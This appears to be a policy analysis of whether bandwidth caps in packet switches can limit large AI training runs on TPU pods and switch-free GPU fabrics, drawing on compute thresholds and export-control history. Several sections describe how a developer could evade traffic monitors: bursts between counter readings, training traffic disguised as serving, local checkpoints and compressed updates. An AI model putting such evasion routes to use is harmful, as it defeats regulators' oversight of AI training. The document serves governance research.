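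Two big American optics companies, Lumentum and Coherent, also sell optical circuit switches. 杨 (2026), in *光通信厂商Lumentum第一季度业绩展望高于市场预期*, lists these switches among the products behind Lumentum's expected growth. Lumentum's revenue rose 83% to about $3.0 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. Coherent expects growth above 60% and its first $4 billion quarter by fiscal 2028, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter*. These figures cover many other products, so they are a poor guide to how many switches either company makes. Ehsan also expects one of Coherent's rivals to be taken over soon, which could leave buyers with fewer independent suppliers of optical equipment.

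Chinese companies could probably supply the parts as well. The optical chip in InfinitePOD's transceiver is made on a 65-nanometre process and the controller on a 28-nanometre one. Both processes are far behind the leading edge, so controls on advanced chipmaking equipment would do little to stop production.

An operator might not need large switches. *ACOS* concludes that arrays of small optical switches could support training across a whole data centre at a cost and speed competitive with packet switches. The simplest of these small switches have one input and two outputs, and the paper cites products from two Chinese suppliers, Gezhi Photonics and GLSUN.

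Common standards make it easier to change suppliers. Opus controls its switch through an interface that supports several widely used protocols, so the same software could work with another maker's switch. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, began work on optical circuit switches in 2025.

### Buying the fabric from Google

For years, other companies could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports the first sales to outside customers. In July 2026, Google executives described TPUs as the start of a commercial hardware business, although the company still keeps most of them (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, 2026). By November, Google's chip business had nearly 100 customers (Rijo, *Google's AI chip business nears 100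 customers*, 2026).

Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026), but Oracle and Google haven't disclosed the models, prices or capacity. Google has also approached cloud providers that Nvidia backs, according to Chen's *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments involve them.

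*Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta is close to a five-year lease for 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a venture of Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone. The terms could still change. Google says an Ironwood superpod uses nearly 10 megawatts, so 375 megawatts could power more than 30 of them.

A buyer who combines several TPU racks also needs the software that sets up the chips' routing tables. It is not clear who will control that software, and the mirrors in any optical switches, when the racks are in another company's building. If Google keeps control, it could still see the size of every slice. If the buyer has control, more companies will be able to run a fabric of thousands of chips without designing any part of it.

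### Keeping thousands of chips working

The parts are affordable and widely available, so the main reason to think only a few integrated companies could run such a fabric is reliability. Shou and colleagues recorded faults in a cluster of about 3,000 GPUs over 160 days and found that, on average, 3.83% of its eight-GPU servers were out of service.

They then simulated how many working GPUs such faults would leave idle when jobs divided each layer among 32 GPUs. A fabric built from 64-chip blocks, like Google's, wasted 10.3%. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which use packet switches, wasted almost as much, at 9.67%. InfinitePOD wasted only 0.44%, because its transceivers could bypass a single failed server.

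Faults in the connections between servers could cause more trouble. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one failed link makes a whole ring inefficient for all-reduce. Their software can borrow a link from other traffic until the patch panel makes a new connection. None of these teams has shown how well such repairs work with thousands of GPUs, where several parts may fail on the same day.

Designing the whole system doesn't remove every obstacle to building a fabric without packet switches. Amazon designs its own chips and software, yet it chose packet switches for most of its newest servers.

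On this evidence, a large operator with a strong network team could probably train dense models on GPUs without packet switches between servers. Making the system reliable would take time, and its links would still be much slower than a TPU pod's. To match Google's links, the operator would need chips designed for the purpose, either its own or Google's. An operator that only wanted to save money might decide a switch-free GPU fabric isn't worth the trouble, but one trying to avoid a governed switch might accept slower training and frequent repairs.

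## Which limits fail when traffic avoids the governed switch

A cap placed in packet switches can slow only the data that crosses them. In a TPU pod, thousands of chips exchange gradients over direct links, so the cap would not affect a training run that fits inside one pod. Such a run on a single Ironwood superpod could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. The cap would still slow ordinary training across several pods, but developers might avoid much of this slowdown by exchanging less data.

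### The argument for a cap in switches

The case for putting the cap in packet switches depends on three premises:

1. Training a large model requires fast links among many chips.
2. The data on those links has to cross packet switches.
3. A regulator can control those switches.

The figures for Llama support the claim that training, at least of the ordinary kind, needs fast links. Controlling the switches depends mostly on tamper resistance and inspection. Limits placed in switches also assume that training data has to cross packet switches, and direct-link fabrics could make that assumption false.

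A cap can work without acting on all of a run's traffic if every run the regulator wants to stop must send essential data through a governed switch and can't easily shrink that data. Gradients passing between two superpods meet this condition. A run inside one superpod sends no gradients through a packet switch, so the cap's usefulness depends on how large a run can get before it needs a second superpod.

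### Where gradients travel on three machines

Packet switches carry all the data between GPUs in AMD's Helios rack, so a regulator who governed every switch in and around the rack could limit training on any number of GPUs. Governing only the scale-out switches would be easier, because they are separate boxes, but it would leave training inside the rack unrestricted. The rack would then be no different from a direct-link group of the same size. Switched groups can also be larger than one rack, and Tom's Hardware puts the maximum for Nvidia's current GPUs at 576.

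On Amazon's Trainium2, the cap would apply only to jobs too large for one 64-chip UltraServer, because those jobs have to use the packet-switched EFA network. On Google's Ironwood, it would apply only to jobs too large for one 9,216-chip superpod.

### How much training fits inside one group

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The number of operations a group of chips can perform is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation (the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice) and the length of the run.

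An Ironwood superpod has a peak speed of 42.5 × 10^18 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, it would perform:

42.5 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations

A Trainium2 UltraServer peaks at 83 × 10^15 operations per second, so the same calculation gives about 2.6 × 10^23.

Llama's training suggests that 40% of peak speed is realistic. Scher and Thiergart report that each group of 128 H100s processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens every 6.2 seconds. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

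At that rate, 128 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days. The pod in Scher and Thiergart's example is therefore similar in scale to a Trainium2 UltraServer, and an Ironwood superpod could do about 330 times as much.

A superpod has enough memory to train a very large model by itself. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy give its shared memory as 1.77 petabytes. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the model, its gradients and the running averages used to update it. At that rate, the superpod could hold about 110 trillion parameters, though it would also need room for intermediate results. On the same basis, the 6 tebibytes that AWS lists for an UltraServer would hold about 410 billion parameters.

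Training data must enter through packet switches, but a cap probably wouldn't keep it out. Training a model of Llama's size, the superpod would process about 7 million tokens per second, or 54 trillion over the 90 days. At 17 bits each, the tokens would take about 116 terabytes, less than 7% of the pod's memory. A single 400-gigabit connection could bring in the whole dataset in under 40 minutes during one of the full-speed periods that Scher and Thiergart would allow for loading models.

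### How these totals compare with thresholds and current models

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They set these thresholds low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, would exceed the upper limit.

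The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Such models face extra duties but are not banned. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update the threshold without full approval from the European Parliament.

Figures for the leading models are less certain. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Ritchie (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outside estimates like this can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that most recent frontier models have none.

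In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic published its record of how well its successive models predict text. According to a discussion thread about that release, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic says most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, and many used considerably less. The largest may have used more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27.

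The table gives the time each machine would need to reach these totals at 40% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic.

| Operations | Significance | Trainium2 UltraServer | Ironwood superpod | TPU 8t superpod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty requires monitoring | 3.5 days | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty bans training | 349 days | 16 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act presumes systemic risk | 9.5 years | 7 days | 5 days |
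| 10^26 | Most of Anthropic's recent frontier models used no more | 95 years | 68 days | 48 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Estimate for Grok 4 | 477 years | 340 days | 239 days |

A cap in packet switches therefore could not enforce either the treaty's ban or the EU threshold on Google's machines. A developer could exceed both limits within about a week, and match most of Anthropic's recent frontier models in about ten weeks, without sending gradients through a packet switch. The cap would be much more useful on Trainium2, where a developer would need four UltraServers to exceed 10^24 operations in 90 days, and their gradients would have to cross EFA.

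For GPUs, whether a limit fails depends on which switches the regulator governs. At the speed of the H100s that trained Llama, a group of 576 GPUs would perform about 1.8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, and current GPUs are faster. A cap that applied only outside such a group would therefore fail to enforce the treaty's ban.

A superpod could also fall below thresholds for the speed of a whole cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 operations per second as an example from regulatory proposals. An Ironwood superpod has less than half that speed. A TPU 8t superpod exceeds 10^20 in 4-bit arithmetic but not in 8-bit.

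Scher and colleagues don't rely on switches alone. Their treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. A Trainium2 UltraServer has the peak speed of about 42 H100s, so even one would have to be in a monitored facility. The inspectors would still need a way to tell what the chips were doing.

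### Changing the assumptions

The totals depend on assumptions that could easily be off by a factor of two. In the table, 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the speed of 8-bit, which is typical.

| Assumptions | Trainium2 UltraServer | Ironwood superpod |
|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation, 90 days, 8-bit | 2.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 30% utilisation | 1.9 × 10^23 | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| 50% utilisation | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
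| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 8.6 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 180 days | 5.2 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 30% utilisation, 30 days, 16-bit | 3.2 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 50% utilisation, 180 days, 8-bit | 6.5 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

The superpod stays above the EU threshold in every row, and the UltraServer stays below the treaty's ban. The comparison with current models is less certain. For example, an Ironwood superpod would need about 136 days instead of 68 to reach 10^26 in 16-bit arithmetic.

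Longer runs would not be unusual. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training since 2018 to longer training times, but it thinks that trend might end after 2027.

Hardware failures would take up some of the time. If Ironwood's host computers fail as often as those in Google's TPU v4 pods, and each again serves four chips, a full superpod would lose about two hosts a day. The developer could keep ten of the 144 racks as spares, which would reduce the total by only 7%.

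Advertised peak speeds can also mislead. AWS lists 332 petaflops for an UltraServer in sparse arithmetic, which skips numbers that are zero. Using that figure would raise the 90-day total to just over 10^24, but developers don't normally train large models with sparse arithmetic. A TPU 8t superpod would reach about 3.8 × 10^26 if its owner could train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, twice its total in 8-bit.

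### What the 2026 prototype would record on a TPU pod

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, published in July 2026, is the most direct test of a bandwidth limit so far, but it used machines whose relevant traffic was easy to find. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the two servers. The four Nvidia A100s had no NVLink, so the two in each server exchanged data over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its attached devices.

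They trained two language models, one dense and one mixture-of-experts, dividing each model's parameters among all four GPUs. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s, and a limit of 1 MB/s kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

The monitoring software read the Ethernet and PCIe counters every 15 seconds. It raised an alarm if traffic between the servers exceeded 1 MB/s or totaled more than 2 GB in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an owner could send short bursts between readings until the hourly alarm went off.

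On a TPU pod, the same software would miss nearly all the important traffic. An Ironwood chip communicates with its host computer over PCIe, but it exchanges gradients with other chips over separate links, which neither set of counters covers. The prototype would have the same problem on GPUs joined by NVLink. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a complete monitor would have to cover every network, and their proposed procedure requires the owner to attest that the software accounts for all links between servers. The owner of a TPU pod could not truthfully attest to this unless the software also read the counters on the chips' own links.

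The traffic it did record might even look like serving. In the Llama-sized example, an Ironwood superpod takes in about 15 MB/s of training text. That is about 6 KB/s for each of its 2,304 host computers, not far below the 10 KB/s that the prototype recorded for serving.

Saving the state of the run would be harder to hide. For a model of Llama's size, the parameters and running averages come to about 2.5 GB per host, enough to set off the hourly alarm. But the owner could keep these copies on drives inside the hosts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also say their method cannot prevent training inside a single cluster. That gap is minor for a cluster of two or four GPUs but serious for a superpod.

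### The largest runs still need packet switches

A defender of the cap could correctly reply that, on current figures, the most ambitious training runs don't fit in one superpod. Matching the estimate for Grok 4 in 90 days would take four Ironwood superpods or three TPU 8t superpods. Matching Greenblatt's guess for Mythos would take eight Ironwood superpods or six TPU 8t superpods. Siman-Tov and Singh say training now needs more power and space than a single data centre has, which is one reason Google built Virgo, the packet-switched network between its newest superpods.

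A cap on that network would restrict Google greatly. Gupta and Mugazambi say the chips on one Virgo network have a combined speed of more than 1,700 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, for 8-bit arithmetic, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* claims that training speed rises almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to a million, which would allow about 2 × 10^28 operations. Limiting each job to one superpod would reduce the largest possible run by a factor of about 100.

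The largest runs are also growing faster than the superpods. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. From Ironwood to the TPU 8t, the superpod's speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose by a factor of only 1.4, and the number of chips rose 4%. If both trends continued, a single superpod would cover a shrinking share of the largest runs.

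However, a regulator would probably care more about what a model can do than about whether its training run was the largest. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with the same amount of computation become more capable each year as methods improve. In a reply in backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could produce a similar model with 10^26. Nesov thinks agreements based on computation could still work because 10^26 operations is a lot, but one Ironwood superpod could perform that many in 68 days.

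A developer could also train for longer. One Ironwood superpod would need 340 days to match the estimate for Grok 4, compared with about 90 for four superpods working together. Scher and Thiergart wanted their limit to make training about a hundred times slower, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin depend on a similar slowdown to deter owners from training slowly. A run of this size on Google's machines would take less than four times as long, and a determined developer might well accept that delay.

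On this evidence, the reply succeeds only for a regulator who wants to stop runs well above 10^26 operations.

### Low-communication training between superpods

Even for larger runs, the cap works only if training between groups needs much more bandwidth than serving does. Low-communication training, in which groups exchange compressed updates only occasionally, makes this gap much smaller. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100 with comparable results, and conclude that limits on connections will probably become less useful over time.

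There is still little evidence for very large models. Scher and Thiergart describe a test in which groups training a model with 150 million parameters exchanged updates every 500 steps and did about as well as in ordinary training. With 1.1 billion parameters, results were slightly worse when groups exchanged updates every 125 steps, and worse still at every 500.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test compression, which could have changed the result of the 2026 prototype's own test of this kind of training. Their ordinary training run lasted about 5,000 seconds, judging by its 10 terabytes of traffic at about 2 GB/s. The low-communication run sent 100 gigabytes in bursts. Spread evenly over 5,000 seconds, that traffic would average 20 MB/s, still well above the 1 MB/s limit. Compressing it a hundredfold as well would reduce the average to 0.2 MB/s and keep it below both alarms.

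Larger pods make the problem worse. When several groups train copies of one model, the traffic at each group's boundary depends on the size of the model and how often the groups exchange updates, not on the number of chips in the group. Serving traffic grows with the number of chips, because more chips can answer more requests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, or 20 KB/s per chip. The table compares this with Scher and Thiergart's estimate for low-communication training of a model of Llama's size.

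| Group | Needed for serving | Needed for low-communication training |
|---|---|---|
| 64 chips | 1.3 MB/s | 13.1 MB/s |
| 128 chips | 2.6 MB/s | 13.1 MB/s |
| 9,216 chips | 184 MB/s | 13.1 MB/s |

The two needs are equal for a group of about 650 chips. In a larger group, a limit high enough for full-speed serving is also high enough for low-communication training with other groups. An Ironwood superpod's serving allowance would be 14 times what this training needs, enough to train a model with up to about 5.7 trillion parameters this way.

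A much lower limit would prevent this but make the superpod nearly useless for serving. At 1 MB/s, each chip could exchange only about 54 tokens per second with users, instead of 10,000. Scher and Thiergart think compression could shrink tokens to less than one bit each, which would bring the superpod's serving needs below 11.5 MB/s. But 11.5 MB/s is so close to 13.1 MB/s that a limit between the two would barely slow the training.

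These figures are rough. The serving rate comes from GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, and a different model or chip could move the crossover point considerably. But the serving allowance for a superpod is so far above the estimated training needs that the problem would probably remain even after fairly large corrections to the figures.

Reinforcement learning could fit under the same limit. Some superpods could run the model and send the text of its attempts to another superpod for training. The superpods running the model would also need updated copies of it from time to time. At 184 MB/s, an uncompressed copy of a Llama-sized model would arrive in about 73 minutes.

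Splitting one model's layers among superpods would be much less effective. At 184 MB/s, even the narrow model in Scher and Thiergart's example, which needs about 10 kilobytes per token, could process only about 18,000 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million per second in Llama's training.

A cap on Trainium2 would work better. An UltraServer needs about 1.3 MB/s for serving, a tenth of what low-communication training of a Llama-sized model would require. But a developer trying to exceed the draft treaty's 10^24 threshold could train a smaller model. A model with 40 billion parameters would have about a tenth as many gradients as Llama, so training it would take about 1.3 MB/s, the same as serving. Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit of 125 KB/s would slow even that run about tenfold, but it would be practical only if the owner could serve users with so little bandwidth.

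## Earlier controls on the connections between computers

Governments have restricted fast connections between computers since at least the 1990s, mostly through export controls. These rules limit what a company may sell abroad, not how much data an owner may send, so they are not a test of a traffic cap inside a data centre. But they show what happens when buyers can get the connections some other way.

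### Custom switches and ordinary clusters

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia. The fastest machines joined hundreds or thousands of processors. According to *High Performance Computers*, part of a 1999 report by a Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, some used custom-made switches that were subject to export control. Others used ordinary network equipment that was cheap and sold worldwide. A switch cost about $2,000, an interface card $1,500 and a cable $100. Officials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said networking added only about 10% to the cost of the computers in a large system.

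In April 1998, Los Alamos National Laboratory used such parts to build Avalon, a cluster of 70 processors, in four days for $150,000. Its theoretical speed was 37,905 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit used in the export rules). At the time, exporting a computer to a civilian buyer in China or Russia required a licence if it exceeded 7,000 MTOPS.

The government raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, but by then clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines while buyers could link many uncontrolled ones. In January 2002, the President announced a further rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes. Faster single computers were also a reason for these increases.

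Some experts thought the threat from clusters was exaggerated. At a 1997 meeting, most of the industry and government specialists agreed that networks of workstations could not match purpose-built supercomputers on many problems, and that a hostile state would need several years to write the software. The Select Committee noted that programs on parallel machines typically ran at 10% to 20% of peak speed, compared with 80% to 90% for well-tuned programs on a Cray supercomputer. Los Alamos officials told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

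These objections are weaker for AI training, because gradient averaging works well on simple networks and the software for it is widely available. However, the gap in hardware speed has widened, which helps the regulator. In 1999, ordinary networks were within 50% of the speed of those in vendor-built parallel computers. Today, a GPU's network card is many times slower than NVLink, so a buyer who can't get the fastest links has a much poorer substitute.

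### Links built into the processor

The transputer, an older British microprocessor, is a closer parallel to TPU pods because its communication links were built into the chip, and engineers could join several hundred chips into one machine. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) judged in *High-Performance Computing*, a US National Research Council paper, that disabling these links was impractical without physically isolating each chip. Manufacturers had already made more than a million transputers, so controlling their sale was difficult too.

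As a partial remedy, the paper suggested circuit boards whose links did not reach the edge connector. Up to 32 transputers on a board could still work together, but they could not communicate with those on other boards. This resembles the fixed set that RAND researchers proposed thirty years later, except that the limit was in the board's wiring. The limit would have applied only to boards made this way, and a buyer who obtained loose transputers could have made ordinary boards.

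Goodman and colleagues contrasted the transputer with Intel's iPSC/860, a parallel computer that used standard processors but passed messages between them through Intel's own routing chips. Those chips were the hardest part to obtain. Modern AI chips share features with both machines. A TPU has its links and router built in, like a transputer, but very few companies can make one. A government can therefore control direct-link fabrics by controlling who gets the chips, which was no longer realistic for transputers.

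### The current control on equipment that joins computers

US export rules still cover some equipment for connecting computers. Entry 4A003.g covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections, if each link carries more than 2.0 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in one direction. This is the entry's text as of August 2026 in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations.

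A note to the entry excludes four kinds of equipment:

- internal connections, such as backplanes and buses
- passive interconnection equipment
- network access controllers, which appear to include ordinary network cards
- communication channel controllers

The wording comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. The EU has updated its list to match the Wassenaar list of December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Hong Kong uses the same threshold. This item last changed in 2010, according to the notes in Hong Kong's list, the Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4*.

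The threshold equals 16 gigabits per second, and a 400-gigabit port is 25 times as fast. Almost any link in a modern AI fabric is fast enough to qualify, so whether the entry applies depends on the equipment's purpose and the exclusions. The table gives the most likely results from a plain reading of the text, but an exporter would need an official classification to be sure.

| Equipment | Likely result under 4A003.g | Reason |
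|---|---|---|
| Packet switch made only to join AI servers | Covered | It combines computers through fast external links |
| General-purpose Ethernet switch | Not covered | Its design serves many other uses |
| Optical circuit switch made for an AI fabric | Unclear | It has powered mirrors but does not process or amplify the signal |
| General-purpose optical circuit switch | Probably not covered | Telecom companies and laboratories use it too |
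| Hand-operated patch panel | Not covered | It is passive |
| Copper backplane in a Trainium2 server | Not covered | It is an internal connection |

A robotic patch panel is another unclear case, because the entry doesn't define "passive". The panel needs power to move the plugs, but once they are in place the light passes through ordinary fibre. A regulator who wanted to include optical switches would do better to name them than to rely on the present wording.

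Another entry, 5A991, does name "optical switching", which US rules define as routing signals in optical form without converting them to electrical ones, as an optical circuit switch does. But the entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which alone do not require a licence for exports to China. 5A991 also covers packet switches, so the law treats most equipment of both kinds as ordinary telecommunications goods.

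The related control on whole computers largely leaves networks out. Since 2006, the United States has measured a computer by its "adjusted peak performance", a formula introduced in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department publishes the same method with its notes, under which exporters are not to add up processors joined by local area networks. A thousand computers on such a network therefore count as a thousand small machines. The formula counts only arithmetic with numbers of at least 64 bits, so a cluster made entirely of AI chips that cannot do such arithmetic would score zero, however fast it could train a model.

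### The 2022 limit on a chip's link speed

In October 2022, the United States tried a different approach and measured the links on the chip itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales to China of certain advanced chips and the computers that contained them. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This figure is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses.
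- Its connections to anything other than memory could carry at least 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions.

Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China that had slower links and did not need a licence. The A800 had the same processing performance as the A100, and the H800 had essentially the same AI performance as the H100, but the A800 and H800 each had only 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

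| Chip | Processing performance | NVLink, both directions | Licence for China under 2022 chip limits | Licence for China under 2023 chip limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it (IFP). The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, which left fewer for computation. IFP argues that Chinese companies would probably have advanced much faster with full access to the best American chips.

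This episode gives little evidence about whether a strict bandwidth cap would work. The H800 could still send 200 GB/s in each direction, 1.6 million times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggest for a whole pod. The rule also did not limit how many chips a buyer could connect. The episode does show that a manufacturer can quickly produce a chip with slower links when a large market depends on it.

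The 2022 test had an advantage over a limit in switches because it applied to a chip's links whatever they connected to. An Ironwood chip, with 1.2 terabytes per second of link bandwidth and a processing performance of about 37,000, would have exceeded the test's limits on both bandwidth and performance. So would a Trainium2 chip, with 1,280 GB/s in both directions and a performance of about 10,400.

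The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition, which put the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a test of performance density (processing performance divided by chip area) to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that each fell below the main limit.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to replace the H800. The H20 computes much more slowly but has faster links, which match the H100's, because the rule no longer limited link speed. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made link speed a criterion again, but in an instruction to one company and not in the general rule. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences.

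The January 2026 rule on sales to China did not restore the link-speed test, and the general rule still had none in August 2026. The eCFR for that month restricts chips with a processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips. The general rule expressly includes TPUs. It still contains a worldwide licence requirement from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), although the Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that framework.

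### Counting computing power instead of connections

The October 2022 rule also restricted sales of chips and computers for use in Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 1,180 cubic metres, or the volume of 400 racks each measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

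The definition doesn't mention switches or link speeds, so removing a machine's packet switches would not change whether it qualifies. An Ironwood superpod would qualify even if it ran 32-bit arithmetic at only 1/200 of its 8-bit speed, as long as its 144 racks were reasonably close together.

IFP estimated that a data centre could hold about 2,700 of Nvidia's H20 chips before it counted as a supercomputer under the rule, which implies 74 teraflops of 32-bit arithmetic per chip. Three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. To stay within the rule, they would have had to spread the chips over nearly 500 data centres, which IFP considered unlikely. Soon afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 because of the risk that the chips would end up in supercomputers.

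That decision concerned future sales and did not require anyone to inspect a data centre. IFP inferred from the size of the order, and from a model Tencent had trained, that Chinese companies were probably building supercomputers. But the rule depends on the seller knowing, or having reason to believe, how the buyer will use the chips. Once the chips have arrived, the seller may have no way to find out.

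A buyer could also try to stay below the limit by spacing racks farther apart. Optical fibre makes this easier because a longer cable adds very little delay, but newer chips make it harder because each rack contains more computing power. The definition's use of 32-bit performance could become a bigger weakness, because developers increasingly train with 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. A chip designed mainly for those formats could do a great deal of training while having little 32-bit performance to count towards the limit.

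The rule may not cover the optical switches either. The equipment categories that IFP lists as covered do not include 5A991, where a general-purpose optical switch would probably belong. A Chinese operator that already had enough chips might therefore be able to import optical switches to connect them, unless another restriction applied.

A definition based on computing power also doesn't distinguish training from serving. A company that used 10,000 chips only to answer users' questions could count as owning a supercomputer under this definition, even if the chips worked in small groups that never exchanged gradients. A bandwidth cap is meant to permit this kind of use.

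## Where a limit could sit instead

To affect training inside a TPU pod, a limit has to act on the direct links, each of which connects a port on one AI chip to a port on another. Links between racks also pass through an optical module (transceiver) at each end, and usually through an optical circuit switch (OCS). A regulator could put a limit at any of these points or have inspectors check the cabling. For pods already in use, the most practical choice is probably to isolate each 64-chip block by changing its cables and to cap the block's ordinary network connections. That would prevent large training runs, including lawful ones.

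### A boundary that inspectors can count

In a TPU v4 or Ironwood pod, each rack holds one block, and 96 optical links connect the block to other chips. An inspector can therefore find every direct link out of the block by examining one rack. Checking the links at ten seconds per fibre would take 16 minutes. One person could check all 144 racks of an Ironwood superpod in about 38 hours.

The owner could isolate a block by unplugging all 96 fibres, but that would leave its chips in a mesh with only 16 links across the middle. A better option is to replace the optical switches' usual connections with 48 short cables joining opposite faces of the block, which would make it a 4×4×4 torus with 32 links across the middle. Either way, the inspector only has to confirm that no fibre leads to another rack.

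Each rack's 16 host computers also connect to the data centre's ordinary network. That traffic crosses a packet switch, so a governed switch could cap it. The regulator would need to limit traffic on both this network and the computing fabric, because blocks could otherwise exchange gradients through whichever remained open.

Together, the two measures would restore much of what a cap in switches loses on a superpod. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, an isolated 64-chip Ironwood block would take 98 days to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which the draft treaty bans training, and 2.7 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The bandwidth cap would also work better, because 64 chips need only about a tenth as much bandwidth for serving as for low-communication training of a Llama-sized model. However, a 64-chip boundary becomes less strict as chips get faster. The same number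 of TPU 8t chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 72 days.

Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable, the highest of the four ratings, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Cameras could cover the time between visits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, five included tamper-proof cameras and five included limits on bandwidth or latency. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors, cameras and technical monitoring to be enough to control chips at declared sites, partly because the authorities could cut a site's power as a last resort.

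They are much less confident about undeclared sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. An Ironwood superpod uses nearly 10 megawatts, so a hidden one could be hard to find. Inspectors would also need production and sales records to know how many chips they should find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

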